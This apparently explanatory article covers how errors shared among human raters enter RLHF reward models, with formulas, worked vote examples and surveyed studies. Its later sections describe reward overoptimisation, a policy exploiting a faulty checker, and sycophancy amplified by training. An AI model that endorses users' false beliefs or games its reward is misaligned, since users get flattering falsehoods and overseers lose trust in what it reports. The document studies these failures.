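# Shared rater traits and correlated errors in human feedback for reward models

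## How human comparisons train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but developers cannot write down as a rule, such as clarity, tact or helpfulness. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version September 2026) discusses it alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and feedback from other language models (LLM judges). Lambert reports that the leading companies still regard their stock of human judgements as a competitive advantage.

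Raters, the people who give these judgements, are mostly paid workers. Many of their mistakes cancel out when enough raters judge the same thing, but some don't. If most raters like long answers, or if they all lack the same piece of knowledge, they err in the same direction, and adding more raters doesn't cancel the errors. Such errors can then get into a language model.

### From a prompt to a policy

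Suppose a user asks which planet has the most moons, and a language model produces two responses. Response a correctly names Saturn in one short sentence. Response b names Jupiter, as many older schoolbooks do, in a confident paragraph with some history about Galileo. A rater reads both responses and picks b. The prompt and its two responses make up a comparison, and the rater's pick is the label.

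Developers collect labels like this in bulk. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), set the pattern. The team hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers the contractors had written. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine responses, which yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that, when the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team solved the problem by keeping each ranking together as one training item.

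A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, r. In practice it is a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. To get from picks to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. If r(a) = 0.5 and r(b) = 1.5, a rater picks b with probability σ(1) = 0.73. A difference of 2 would raise this probability to 0.88, and equal scores would give 0.5. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, so comparisons determine differences in reward but not its absolute level.

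Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if a rater picks b and 1.31 if the rater picks a, and the label with the higher loss causes the larger correction. If 73 of 100 raters pick b, the best-fitting score gap is ln(73/27), or about 1 in favour of Jupiter. The gap is the same whether the 73 know something the other 27 don't or all learned astronomy from the same outdated textbook.

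The last step trains the policy, which is the language model that will answer users. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy, and π_ref the model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint tends to end up with responses that score well and are bad.

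For a given prompt, the exact solution is π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the old model named Saturn and Jupiter equally often, and the reward gap is 1 in Jupiter's favour. With β = 1, the trained policy names Jupiter 73% of the time, matching its share of the vote. With β = 0.2, it names Jupiter more than 99% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large once a policy optimises against it.

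Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty to express the reward as β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that cancels between two responses to the same prompt. The policy then trains directly on the preference labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.

### Where the raters drop out

The score r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the response, but not on the rater. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the assumption behind this: all raters have the same preference mechanism, so a label means the same thing whoever gave it. The standard model can therefore explain disagreement between two raters only as random noise around identical scores. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the model treats all of the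 remaining 27% as this noise.

When the assumption is false, training still produces rewards. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and a separately fitted reward for each response, these rewards rank responses by their Borda score, a quantity from voting theory. Here, the Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn rival. The rewards follow this ranking because, at the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response equals its actual win rate, and a higher win rate requires a higher reward. A response that does well against most rivals can therefore get a higher reward than one that most raters prefer to it. Many developers also reduce several labels on a comparison to a majority vote before training, which discards the size of the majority.

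Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not change this. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it replaces an explicit reward with an implicit one but provides no theory of whose preferences count.

Often only one person labels a comparison, so there is no majority to take. Ouyang and colleagues collected a single label for most of their comparisons to save money. One of the four preference datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also has only one label for most comparisons. Measuring how raters split required at least two labels per comparison, so the paper could use only the small part of the dataset that had them. *ResponseRank* (2025) used the MultiPref dataset, which has four labels per comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers. Its experiments trained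 on only one of the four, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

Preference datasets also often omit which rater gave each label. They are usually lists of triples (prompt, chosen response, rejected response) with no column for the rater. MultiPref is an exception and records which of its 227 raters gave each label. Even less information is available about the datasets behind actual products. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them, so outsiders can seldom work out who labelled what. Without that information, an analyst who finds that long responses win 60% of the time cannot tell whether a few raters always pick the longer response or all of them slightly prefer it.

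### Slips, systematic errors and tastes

The label is the same whether the rater who picked Jupiter was tired and clicked the wrong button, believed that Jupiter has the most moons, or didn't much care about the fact and preferred a full paragraph to a one-line answer.

Random slips don't consistently favor one kind of answer, so averaging removes them. A rater who made one would probably not repeat it if shown the same comparison a week later. Slips and general inconsistency seem to be common. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks at pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Because the prompts were similar but not identical, some of those gaps may be sensible,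 and the figures are better read as an upper bound on inconsistency than as an estimate of it.

For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people from a graduate computer science course judge 720 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset in two ways, once by picking the better response and once by scoring each response separately. Two people saw each comparison. The same person gave matching judgments in both formats, including no preference both times, in 60% of cases, while two different people doing the picking task agreed in 59%. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.50 within raters and 0.40 between them, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of what looks like disagreement between people could therefore be people disagreeing with themselves. However, Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that scoring and picking measure related but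 different things. They also found that the comparisons that divided raters in one format were mostly not the ones that divided them in the other, which makes it hard to attribute the disagreement to a fixed set of ambiguous items.

A systematic error has a direction. It comes from a rater trait, an unobserved characteristic of the person such as a belief, a habit or a gap in knowledge, and it occurs whenever a response has the attribute that triggers the trait. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rater who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. The trait in this example is being easily impressed by confidence, which is the attribute.

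The harm a rater's trait does depends on how many other raters share it. If one rater overvalues confidence, another undervalues it and a third doesn't notice it, their errors are independent, and averaging reduces them as it does random slips. These errors are rater-specific, even though each rater is consistently wrong. Error that raters have in common on a given response is shared error, and the average of a thousand raters contains as much of it as the average of ten.

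Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias", while labels from LLM judges are low-noise and high-bias. This comparison is plausible, since thousands of labels from one model all carry its quirks. But having less bias than LLM judges does not mean that human raters' shared error is small. In a chapter on collecting preference data, Lambert warns of several biases, including preferences for length and flattery, that easily pass into the finished model.

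Taste differs from slips and systematic errors because there may be nothing to correct. Two reasonable people can want different answers to a request for a poem or for advice about a quarrel. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset designed to record such differences. The 3,603 raters, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, were told to go by their own opinion rather than an external rubric, so disagreeing with the majority is not in itself a mistake.

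### What counts as an error

A label is wrong only relative to some standard, and developers often leave that standard unstated. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a rater might have. If the rater stands in for the designers, a label is wrong when the designers would have decided otherwise. If the rater supplies evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, a label is wrong when it doesn't match the fact or the community's view. If the rater has a kind of authority, as a member of a representative group whose decision settles the matter, a reasonable judgement can hardly be wrong except through an accidental slip.

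The same label can be an error in one of these roles but not in another. Coyne places InstructGPT in the first group because its designers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases, and treated 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft threshold when they chose raters. Such screening increases agreement, but it may also select raters who are more alike in their traits than the applicants were. The instructions asked for outputs that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards, and Coyne thinks that raters given such wording will apply different standards within a single dataset. If so, some of what analysts count as noise comes from raters answering different questions.

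In the problem statement "Systematic human error", the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, treats the target as an output's "in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can discern it at the time. It also assumes that the model knows more about the task than its raters do. The statement is part of the research agenda of AISI's Alignment Project, on the page *Cognitive Science*. It lists reasons why human judgements could consistently distort training: idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots. AISI asks for ways of collecting judgements that keep this distortion small.

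That second assumption makes shared error more likely, since raters who all find a task too hard to judge will tend to rely on the same surface cues. Of the listed causes, idiosyncratic priors differ from person to person, whereas many cognitive biases are common to nearly everyone. Pooling several raters, which AISI suggests testing, should therefore help with idiosyncratic priors but do little about a bias that all the raters share.

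The assumption of a knowable quality is reasonable for whether computer code runs or how many moons Saturn has. It fails for matters of taste, because there is no fact about which of two good poems is better for all raters to get wrong together. AISI's own researchers make this distinction in *AI alignment is a human problem*, where Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased judgement and contested values as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. In the sections that follow, "error" means a miss against a quality that is knowable in principle, and cases where the target is somebody's taste are labelled as such.

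Statisticians studied these problems long before language models existed, and the methods come mainly from two traditions. Psychometrics is the study of measurement by tests and ratings. In a typical case, several examiners mark a set of essays, some more harshly than others, and the analyst tries to give each essay a score that doesn't depend on who marked it. Latent class analysis estimates hidden categories rather than the scores that psychometrics mostly deals with. For example, several clinicians or diagnostic tests may give a verdict on whether a patient has a disease when no one has the true answer. The analyst uses the pattern of verdicts to estimate both the patient's probable state and how often each clinician or test is wrong. Researchers later applied the same idea to crowd workers labelling data online. In both traditions the data show who judged what, and some recent reward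 models have begun to restore that information.

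## What a shared trait does to votes, rewards and policies

Suppose J raters each score the same response, and let e_j be the amount by which rater j misses its true quality. That error has two parts:

e_j = c + u_j

Here c is the shared error and u_j is the error specific to rater j. Both vary from one response to the next. If the raters are easily impressed by confidence, c is near zero on a plainly written response and large on an overconfident one. An error that was the same for every response would do no harm because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant still ranks every response correctly.

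### What averaging removes

We express c and u_j as deviations from their averages over many responses, so each has mean zero, and we assume they are independent of one another. If σ² is the variance of one rater's error and ρ is the fraction of that variance due to c, then ρ is also the correlation between any two raters' errors, because c is the only part they share.

The average error of the panel is c plus the average of the u_j. The variance of c stays at ρσ² however many raters there are, and the variance of the averaged u_j shrinks to (1 − ρ)σ²/J. Together they give

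Var(mean error) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five raters, ρ = 0.3 and σ² = 1, the variance is 0.2 + 0.24 = 0.44. Independent errors would have brought it down to 0.20. Dividing σ² by the panel's variance gives the number of independent raters whose average would be just as precise:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

By this formula, five raters are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 3.3. A developer who goes from five raters to a hundred therefore pays twenty times as much for one more effective rater. The maximum for any number of raters is 1/ρ, which here also rounds to 3.3.

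Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked this out for a decision maker who consults several experts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the same formula for panels of LLM judges and reward models.

Nobody has directly measured ρ for people who compare AI outputs, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). The nearest figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which had nine LLM judges decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies a ρ of only 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli counted any departure from the majority of 100 human raters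 as an error. This scoring treats a mistake that most people make as a correct answer, so the figures probably overstate how independent the human raters were.

Studies of human experts report much higher correlations. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites 0.60 among thirteen *Time* magazine staff who forecast advertising pages, and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. But these are correlations between judgements, and two experts who are both right also agree, so the figures can't be used as values of ρ.

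In their model, an expert's opinion is a weighted average of the available cues plus some noise. Experts' opinions correlate more when the cues are correlated and when the experts weight them similarly. Raters who can't check a fact and rely on length, tone and formatting instead would fit that description well. Noise lowers the correlation, so careless raters can look more independent than careful ones without being more accurate.

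### A worked vote

Most raters of AI outputs pick a winner instead of giving a score, and a majority vote behaves differently from an average. Suppose each rater picks the better response 80% of the time on ordinary comparisons, but only 40% of the time on the one comparison in five where a trait shared by all the raters favours the worse response. The raters judge independently within each kind of comparison. A single rater is right 72% of the time overall (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40%).

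| Raters | Majority right, ordinary comparisons | Majority right, trait comparisons | Majority right overall | Overall, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 81.7% | 86.2% |
| 13 | 99% | 23% | 84.0% | 95.6% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% | 80.4% | nearly 100% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 100% |

A majority vote of five raters is more accurate than one rater, but less accurate than a vote of five independent raters with the same 72% accuracy. Accuracy falls beyond thirteen raters. By then the majority is almost always right on ordinary comparisons, so extra votes help little there. On comparisons that trigger the trait, each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong response, and adding votes makes a wrong majority nearly certain. A very large crowd gets every ordinary comparison right and every comparison that triggers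 the trait wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80%.

The last column is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which the probability that a majority of independent, better-than-chance voters is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Dietrich and List (2004) showed in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the accuracy of such a jury instead approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. For example, adding jurors won't help if the evidence is an innocent person's hair that blew onto the crime scene.

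According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a group's accuracy never falls as the group grows if, for any margin, voters are above chance by that margin at least as often as they are below chance by it. The raters in the table don't meet this condition, because they are ten points below chance on a fifth of the comparisons and never ten points above.

J_eff is a poor guide to these effects. Across all comparisons, the correlation between two raters' mistakes in the example is only about 0.13, which limits J_eff to nearly eight raters. Seven independent raters with 72% accuracy would reach a correct majority 90% of the time, but the crowd in the example never comes close to that. J_eff describes the precision of an average, and a majority vote can go wrong in ways that a single correlation doesn't capture.

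### Why disagreement misses the shared part

Developers often treat disagreement between raters as a warning sign and agreement as reassurance. For scores, a natural measure of disagreement is D, the average squared distance between each rater's score and the panel's mean. Subtracting the mean from rater j's score leaves

(c + u_j) − (c + mean of u) = u_j − mean of u

The shared error cancels out of D, which on average equals (J − 1)/J times the variance of u_j, or 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the panel of five above. If the variance of the shared error rises tenfold, from 0.3 to 3, and nothing else changes, the variance of the panel's mean error rises from 0.44 to 3.14, but D is still 0.56. If some raters are habitually harsher than others, that difference also adds to D. Afrin and Shihab prove that c can't be recovered from the scores alone, because the same scores would result if the responses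 really were that much better.

Unanimous votes have the same weakness. In the worked example, all five raters agree on 28% of comparisons and are wrong on 5.6% of those. With independent errors, 0.9% of unanimous votes would be wrong. Kohli found a wider gap among the nine LLM judges, who were wrong on 9.1% of the items they all agreed on, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

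Developers with money for a few extra labels often spend it on the comparisons where the first raters disagreed. This is a sensible way to reduce rater-specific error, but it is risky because it misses the comparisons where the same thing misled every rater.

### Traits that everyone holds and traits of a group

In the worked vote, all the raters hold the trait. A trait that only some raters hold has a further effect, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a small model to separate the two. They model a temporary state, such as distress after hours of disturbing material, but the arithmetic is the same for a lasting trait. If the trait affects a fraction f of the labels and changes the probability of picking a given response by δ in those labels, the average label shifts by fδ. If everyone holds the trait, f is 1 and the shift is δ. If a fifth of the raters hold it and it moves them by 15 percentage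 points, the shift is 3 points. Collecting more labels from the same mix of people doesn't reduce the shift, even if the labels are independent.

A group trait also makes labels from the same group resemble one another, so a workforce is less informative than its headcount suggests. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, say for five contractors, and the correlation within a group is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration. The effective number of raters is then 1,000/(1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48. Whatever the exact correlation, hiring from many groups dilutes a trait that is peculiar to one of them, but not a trait that people in every group hold.

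Shared rater traits matter even when only one rater judges each comparison, as is often the case. A reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it pools what it learns from comparisons with similar attributes. An error tied to an attribute turns up in all of those comparisons, so pooling does not average it out.

If 10,000 people each label one comparison between a confident wrong answer and a modest right one, and each has a 60% chance of picking the confident answer, about 6,000 labels will favour it. The statistical uncertainty on that 60% is about one percentage point either way. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41 in favour of the wrong answers, and a larger dataset would only make that estimate more precise.

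Random errors behave quite differently. Suppose 80% of labels favour the better response, and coin flips then replace a quarter of all labels. The share falls to 72.5% and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.97, but the better response still gets the higher reward. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test on which guessing gives 0.5. With half the labels random, it scored 0.757. These results suggest that a reward model can tolerate a lot of random error, but they aren't evidence that it can tolerate a much smaller amount of error in one direction.

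Actual label errors fall somewhere between these two cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes them as dependent on the comparison, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

### Selecting the best of K

The simplest way to optimise against a reward is best-of-K selection, which draws K responses, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The selected response is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high. The largest upward error among the candidates tends to grow with K.

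Afrin and Shihab put a bound on the effect. Let v be the variance of the error in the averaged score, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. For any positive t, the expected value of the largest of K errors is at most (log K)/t + tv/2. Choosing the t that makes this smallest gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

For the panel of five with v = 0.44, the bound is 1.56 at K = 16 and 2.21 at K = 256, in units of a single rater's typical error. With an unlimited number of such raters, v would be 0.30 and the bound at K = 256 would be 1.82. If the raters' errors were independent, both v and the bound would fall to zero as the number of raters grew.

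These are worst cases. If true quality is normally distributed with variance 1 and unrelated to the error, best-of-16 selection with v = 0.44 overstates the winner's quality by about 0.65 on average. Selection still helps a good deal, since the winner's true quality averages about 1.47, compared with 0 for a random response and 1.77 for the best of the sixteen. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

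On school mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each, averaging five real reward models raised the share of problems on which the selected answer was correct by 2.8 percentage points over single models, and reduced the overstatement. In a separate test, panels of four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. The language model that wrote the answers in the five-model test was very weak, getting only 3% of them correct, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other settings.

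These ensemble results concern LLM judges and reward models, and Afrin and Shihab ran no experiments with people. The variance formula applies unchanged to human raters because it requires only that errors have a common variance and correlation. The result on disagreement applies when several people score the same response on a comparable scale. It doesn't apply directly when each rater just picks one response, and it can't be used when each comparison has only one label.

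In the best-of-K bound, v has to be the variance of the reward model's error, because the reward model, rather than a panel of people, scores all K candidates while a policy trains. That error includes any shared error the model learned from the raters and any error of its own.

### When more optimisation makes responses worse

Training a policy magnifies reward gaps, as the Jupiter example showed, so even a very small gap can matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a trait that raises the probability of picking one response from 50% to 53%, which changes the fitted reward gap by 0.12. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a policy that was equally likely to produce either response before training would then produce the favoured one 77% of the time. With the gap of 0.41 for the confident wrong answers above, it would do so 98% of the time.

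Reward overoptimisation is the stage at which the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In the standard experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models on its labels. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off or declined.

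Aouad and colleagues also account for the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL budget B, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, B), so optimising much beyond B = log M brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. This law closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 22%.

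Their theory assumes that label errors are independent given the true rewards, and their experiments treat a 70-billion-parameter reward model as always right, so neither accounts for errors that raters share. If raters share a trait, a larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the rewards they act on, including the trait's influence. A developer who took M as a reason to optimise harder would then push the policy further towards the trait. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimisation, with diminishing gains, but new feedback from people with the same trait would not correct the errors it causes.

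A flawed reward doesn't always make true quality decline. In the example with normally distributed errors, true quality keeps rising with K, but more slowly than it should. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists several other patterns that researchers have derived, including immediate decline and a decline followed by improvement. The outcome depends largely on whether the policy can produce more of the attribute that raters overvalue, and on how much quality is lost when it does. Some extra detail improves an answer, but length is a bad case because a policy can keep lengthening its answers long after the detail has stopped helping, and raters who like length will keep rewarding it.

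Errors that a policy can't exploit are closer to noise. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews evidence from training with automatic checkers. In one experiment, faulty tests for programming tasks let some wrong programs pass. This inflated the reward during training but did not change accuracy on new problems, and the policy did not get more wrong programs past the tests over 800 training steps. In another experiment, a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

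### How a taste for agreement becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy, the habit of endorsing what a user believes even when it is false, is the best-studied case of the whole chain from raters to policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training makes it worse. Let g be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty,

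change in P(g = 1) = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

where the covariance and the expectation are over responses from the old model to the same prompt. Sycophancy rises exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when endorsing responses have the higher average of exp(r/β). Under light optimisation (a large β) this reduces to a comparison of ordinary averages: sycophancy rises if endorsing responses get a higher mean reward than correcting ones.

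Suppose the old model endorses the false belief 30% of the time, and every endorsing response scores 0.41 higher than every correcting one. Training with β = 1 raises the rate to 39%, and training with β = 0.1 raises it to 96%. Shapira and colleagues note that training has little to amplify in a model that almost never endorses the belief. A low starting rate protects less as optimisation gets stronger. A model that starts at 1% goes to 1.5% with β = 1, but to 37% with β = 0.1.

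Strong optimisation can increase sycophancy even when correcting responses score better on average. The exponential gives far more weight to the highest rewards, so a few endorsing responses with exceptionally high scores can be enough to cause the increase.

The reward gap comes from the labels, and only comparisons between an endorsing and a correcting response can create it. For each such pair, take the log-odds that a rater prefers the endorsing response, and average them. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, the mean reward gap has the same sign as this average. (If it describes them only approximately, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on the misfit.)

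The reward can favour correction on average even when the endorsing response wins most pairs. For example, suppose raters prefer the endorsing response 55% of the time in nine pairs, and 5% of the time in a tenth, where the endorsement is outrageous. The average log-odds is −0.11, so the reward favours correction. A mild trait can therefore do no damage if raters reject the worst endorsements often enough.

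Two different traits could produce a positive average. Raters may like responses that support the user, whether or not they share the user's belief. Or they may share the user's misconception and pick the response they think is true. Shapira and colleagues suspect the second trait is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, but they haven't tested this.

Their experiments start from the reward model. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, they generated 64 responses per prompt that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing responses had the higher mean reward. As N grew, best-of-N selection (also called best-of-K) made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

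This is good evidence that rewards shape behaviour, but the evidence that raters' shared traits shape rewards is weaker, because the experiments included no raters. It consists of the theorems, which assume unlimited data, and an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. On most prompts, the reward models also scored the correction higher, so any preference the raters had for agreement was usually not strong enough to determine which response scored higher.

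Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the policy that would stop the amplification. It amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief in the prompt. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.41, the size of the gap. They did not test the correction, which requires knowing which beliefs are false and having a detector for responses that endorse them. Such a detector makes errors, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them.

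## Shared traits found in preference data

Researchers usually begin by looking for an average tilt in preference labels. When only one of the two responses in a comparison has some attribute, such as a bulleted list, a tilt toward that attribute means that response wins more than half the time. A tilt can distort a reward model, but it doesn't show whether all the raters lean slightly or a few lean strongly. Finding out requires many labels per person and a record of who gave each one. Evidence of correlated errors is harder to get, because several people have to judge the same responses and someone has to know which response is better.

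Few studies meet all these conditions. Most published evidence concerns tilts, and researchers have usually inferred the trait from the labels instead of measuring it in the raters.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested how length affects lawyers' judgements of legal documents. Practising attorneys compared documents that a language model had been prompted to write at three levels of quality. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The team then gave 12 of the attorneys altered versions of pairs they had already judged. In each pair, the team kept the "excellent" document and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent document by about as much as the old version had been shorter. Over 300 judgements, the excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

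Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part that goes with length (L) and a remainder (Q), on the assumption that the reversal changes only the sign of L:

before = 50 + Q + L, after = 50 + Q − L

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about two thirds of the attorneys' original preference for the better documents is associated with length. The 95% interval for L is wide, from 5.7 to 20.5 points. L may also include real quality, since a longer document can contain more useful analysis. The attorneys were not simply picking the longer document, because that would have identified the better one 99.3% of the time in the original study, and they identified it 66.9% of the time. The experiment shows only an average tendency, because there were just three cases in which more than one attorney judged the same pair.

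Crowd workers seem less impressed by length without content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one attribute at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute. The correlation between having more of the attribute and winning the majority vote averaged −0.12 across the five attributes, so people mildly disliked the exaggerated versions. Lists were an exception, as human majorities picked the list version about as often as reward models, which picked it in 89.5% of pairs.

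The padding in these rewrites was deliberately redundant, while the attorneys' longer documents may have contained more substance. A preference for thoroughness would explain both results if people treat length as a sign of it. For reward models, the average correlation was +0.36, so part of what looks like a rater trait in a finished reward model may come from training. Raters' preferences also contribute. In 2,500 comparisons from those models' training data, responses with a list beat those without one 65.5% of the time, and responses with jargon beat those without it 54.4% of the time.

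These preferences vary with language. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, reports that human raters slightly preferred the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on its English labels led a policy to use more headings, bold text and lists, while the one trained on its multilingual labels seemed to reward this formatting less.

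Rater preferences vary from person to person. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets without choosing in advance which attributes to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks down the difference between two responses into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature. They then estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, heavy formatting raised that chance by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a five-country dataset, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points.

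Community Alignment records who gave each label, so the team could let the effect of prose over lists vary between raters. Assuming these effects are normally distributed, they estimated a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42 (in log-odds per standard deviation of the feature). By that estimate, about 18% of raters prefer prose and the rest prefer lists, so a reward model trained only on labels from that 18% would score prose above lists. Raters differed far less on every other attribute.

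The preference for lists is also one of the few that researchers can check against the raters' own words. In 5,000 comparisons with written explanations, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature that the method had flagged for that comparison, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features. Preferring a list is not an error. One rater wrote that the list format made a cycling route easier to understand.

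Raters are less consistent about confidence, and evidently don't share a general preference for it. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowd workers' choices, a response that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points, and on Reddit a definitive answer gained 8. In PRISM, where the raters often discussed subjects like abortion and religion, a definitive opinion lost 8 points and a refusal to give any opinion lost 14. These estimates don't show whether the confident answers that won were wrong, because Movva and colleagues filtered out questions with objectively correct answers.

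### Agreement with the user

The claim that raters reward agreement goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 attributes, such as whether one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. For each attribute i, φ_i is 1 if response a has more of it, −1 if response b does, and 0 otherwise. The model is

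P(a preferred to b) = σ(Σ α_i φ_i)

where α_i is the effect of attribute i with the others held fixed. The 23 attributes predicted unseen labels with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive attributes, though not always the first. The effects were modest. No attribute changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 points, and truthfulness also helped a response.

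This is a tilt inferred from labels, and it mixes error with good judgement, because a response that agrees with a user who is right deserves to win. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases. An LLM judge decided whether each claim by a user was valid and scored how strongly each response endorsed it. On a test set of 299 items, the judge's verdict on whether a response agreed inappropriately matched the human majority 92% of the time. The team then calculated how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

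| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
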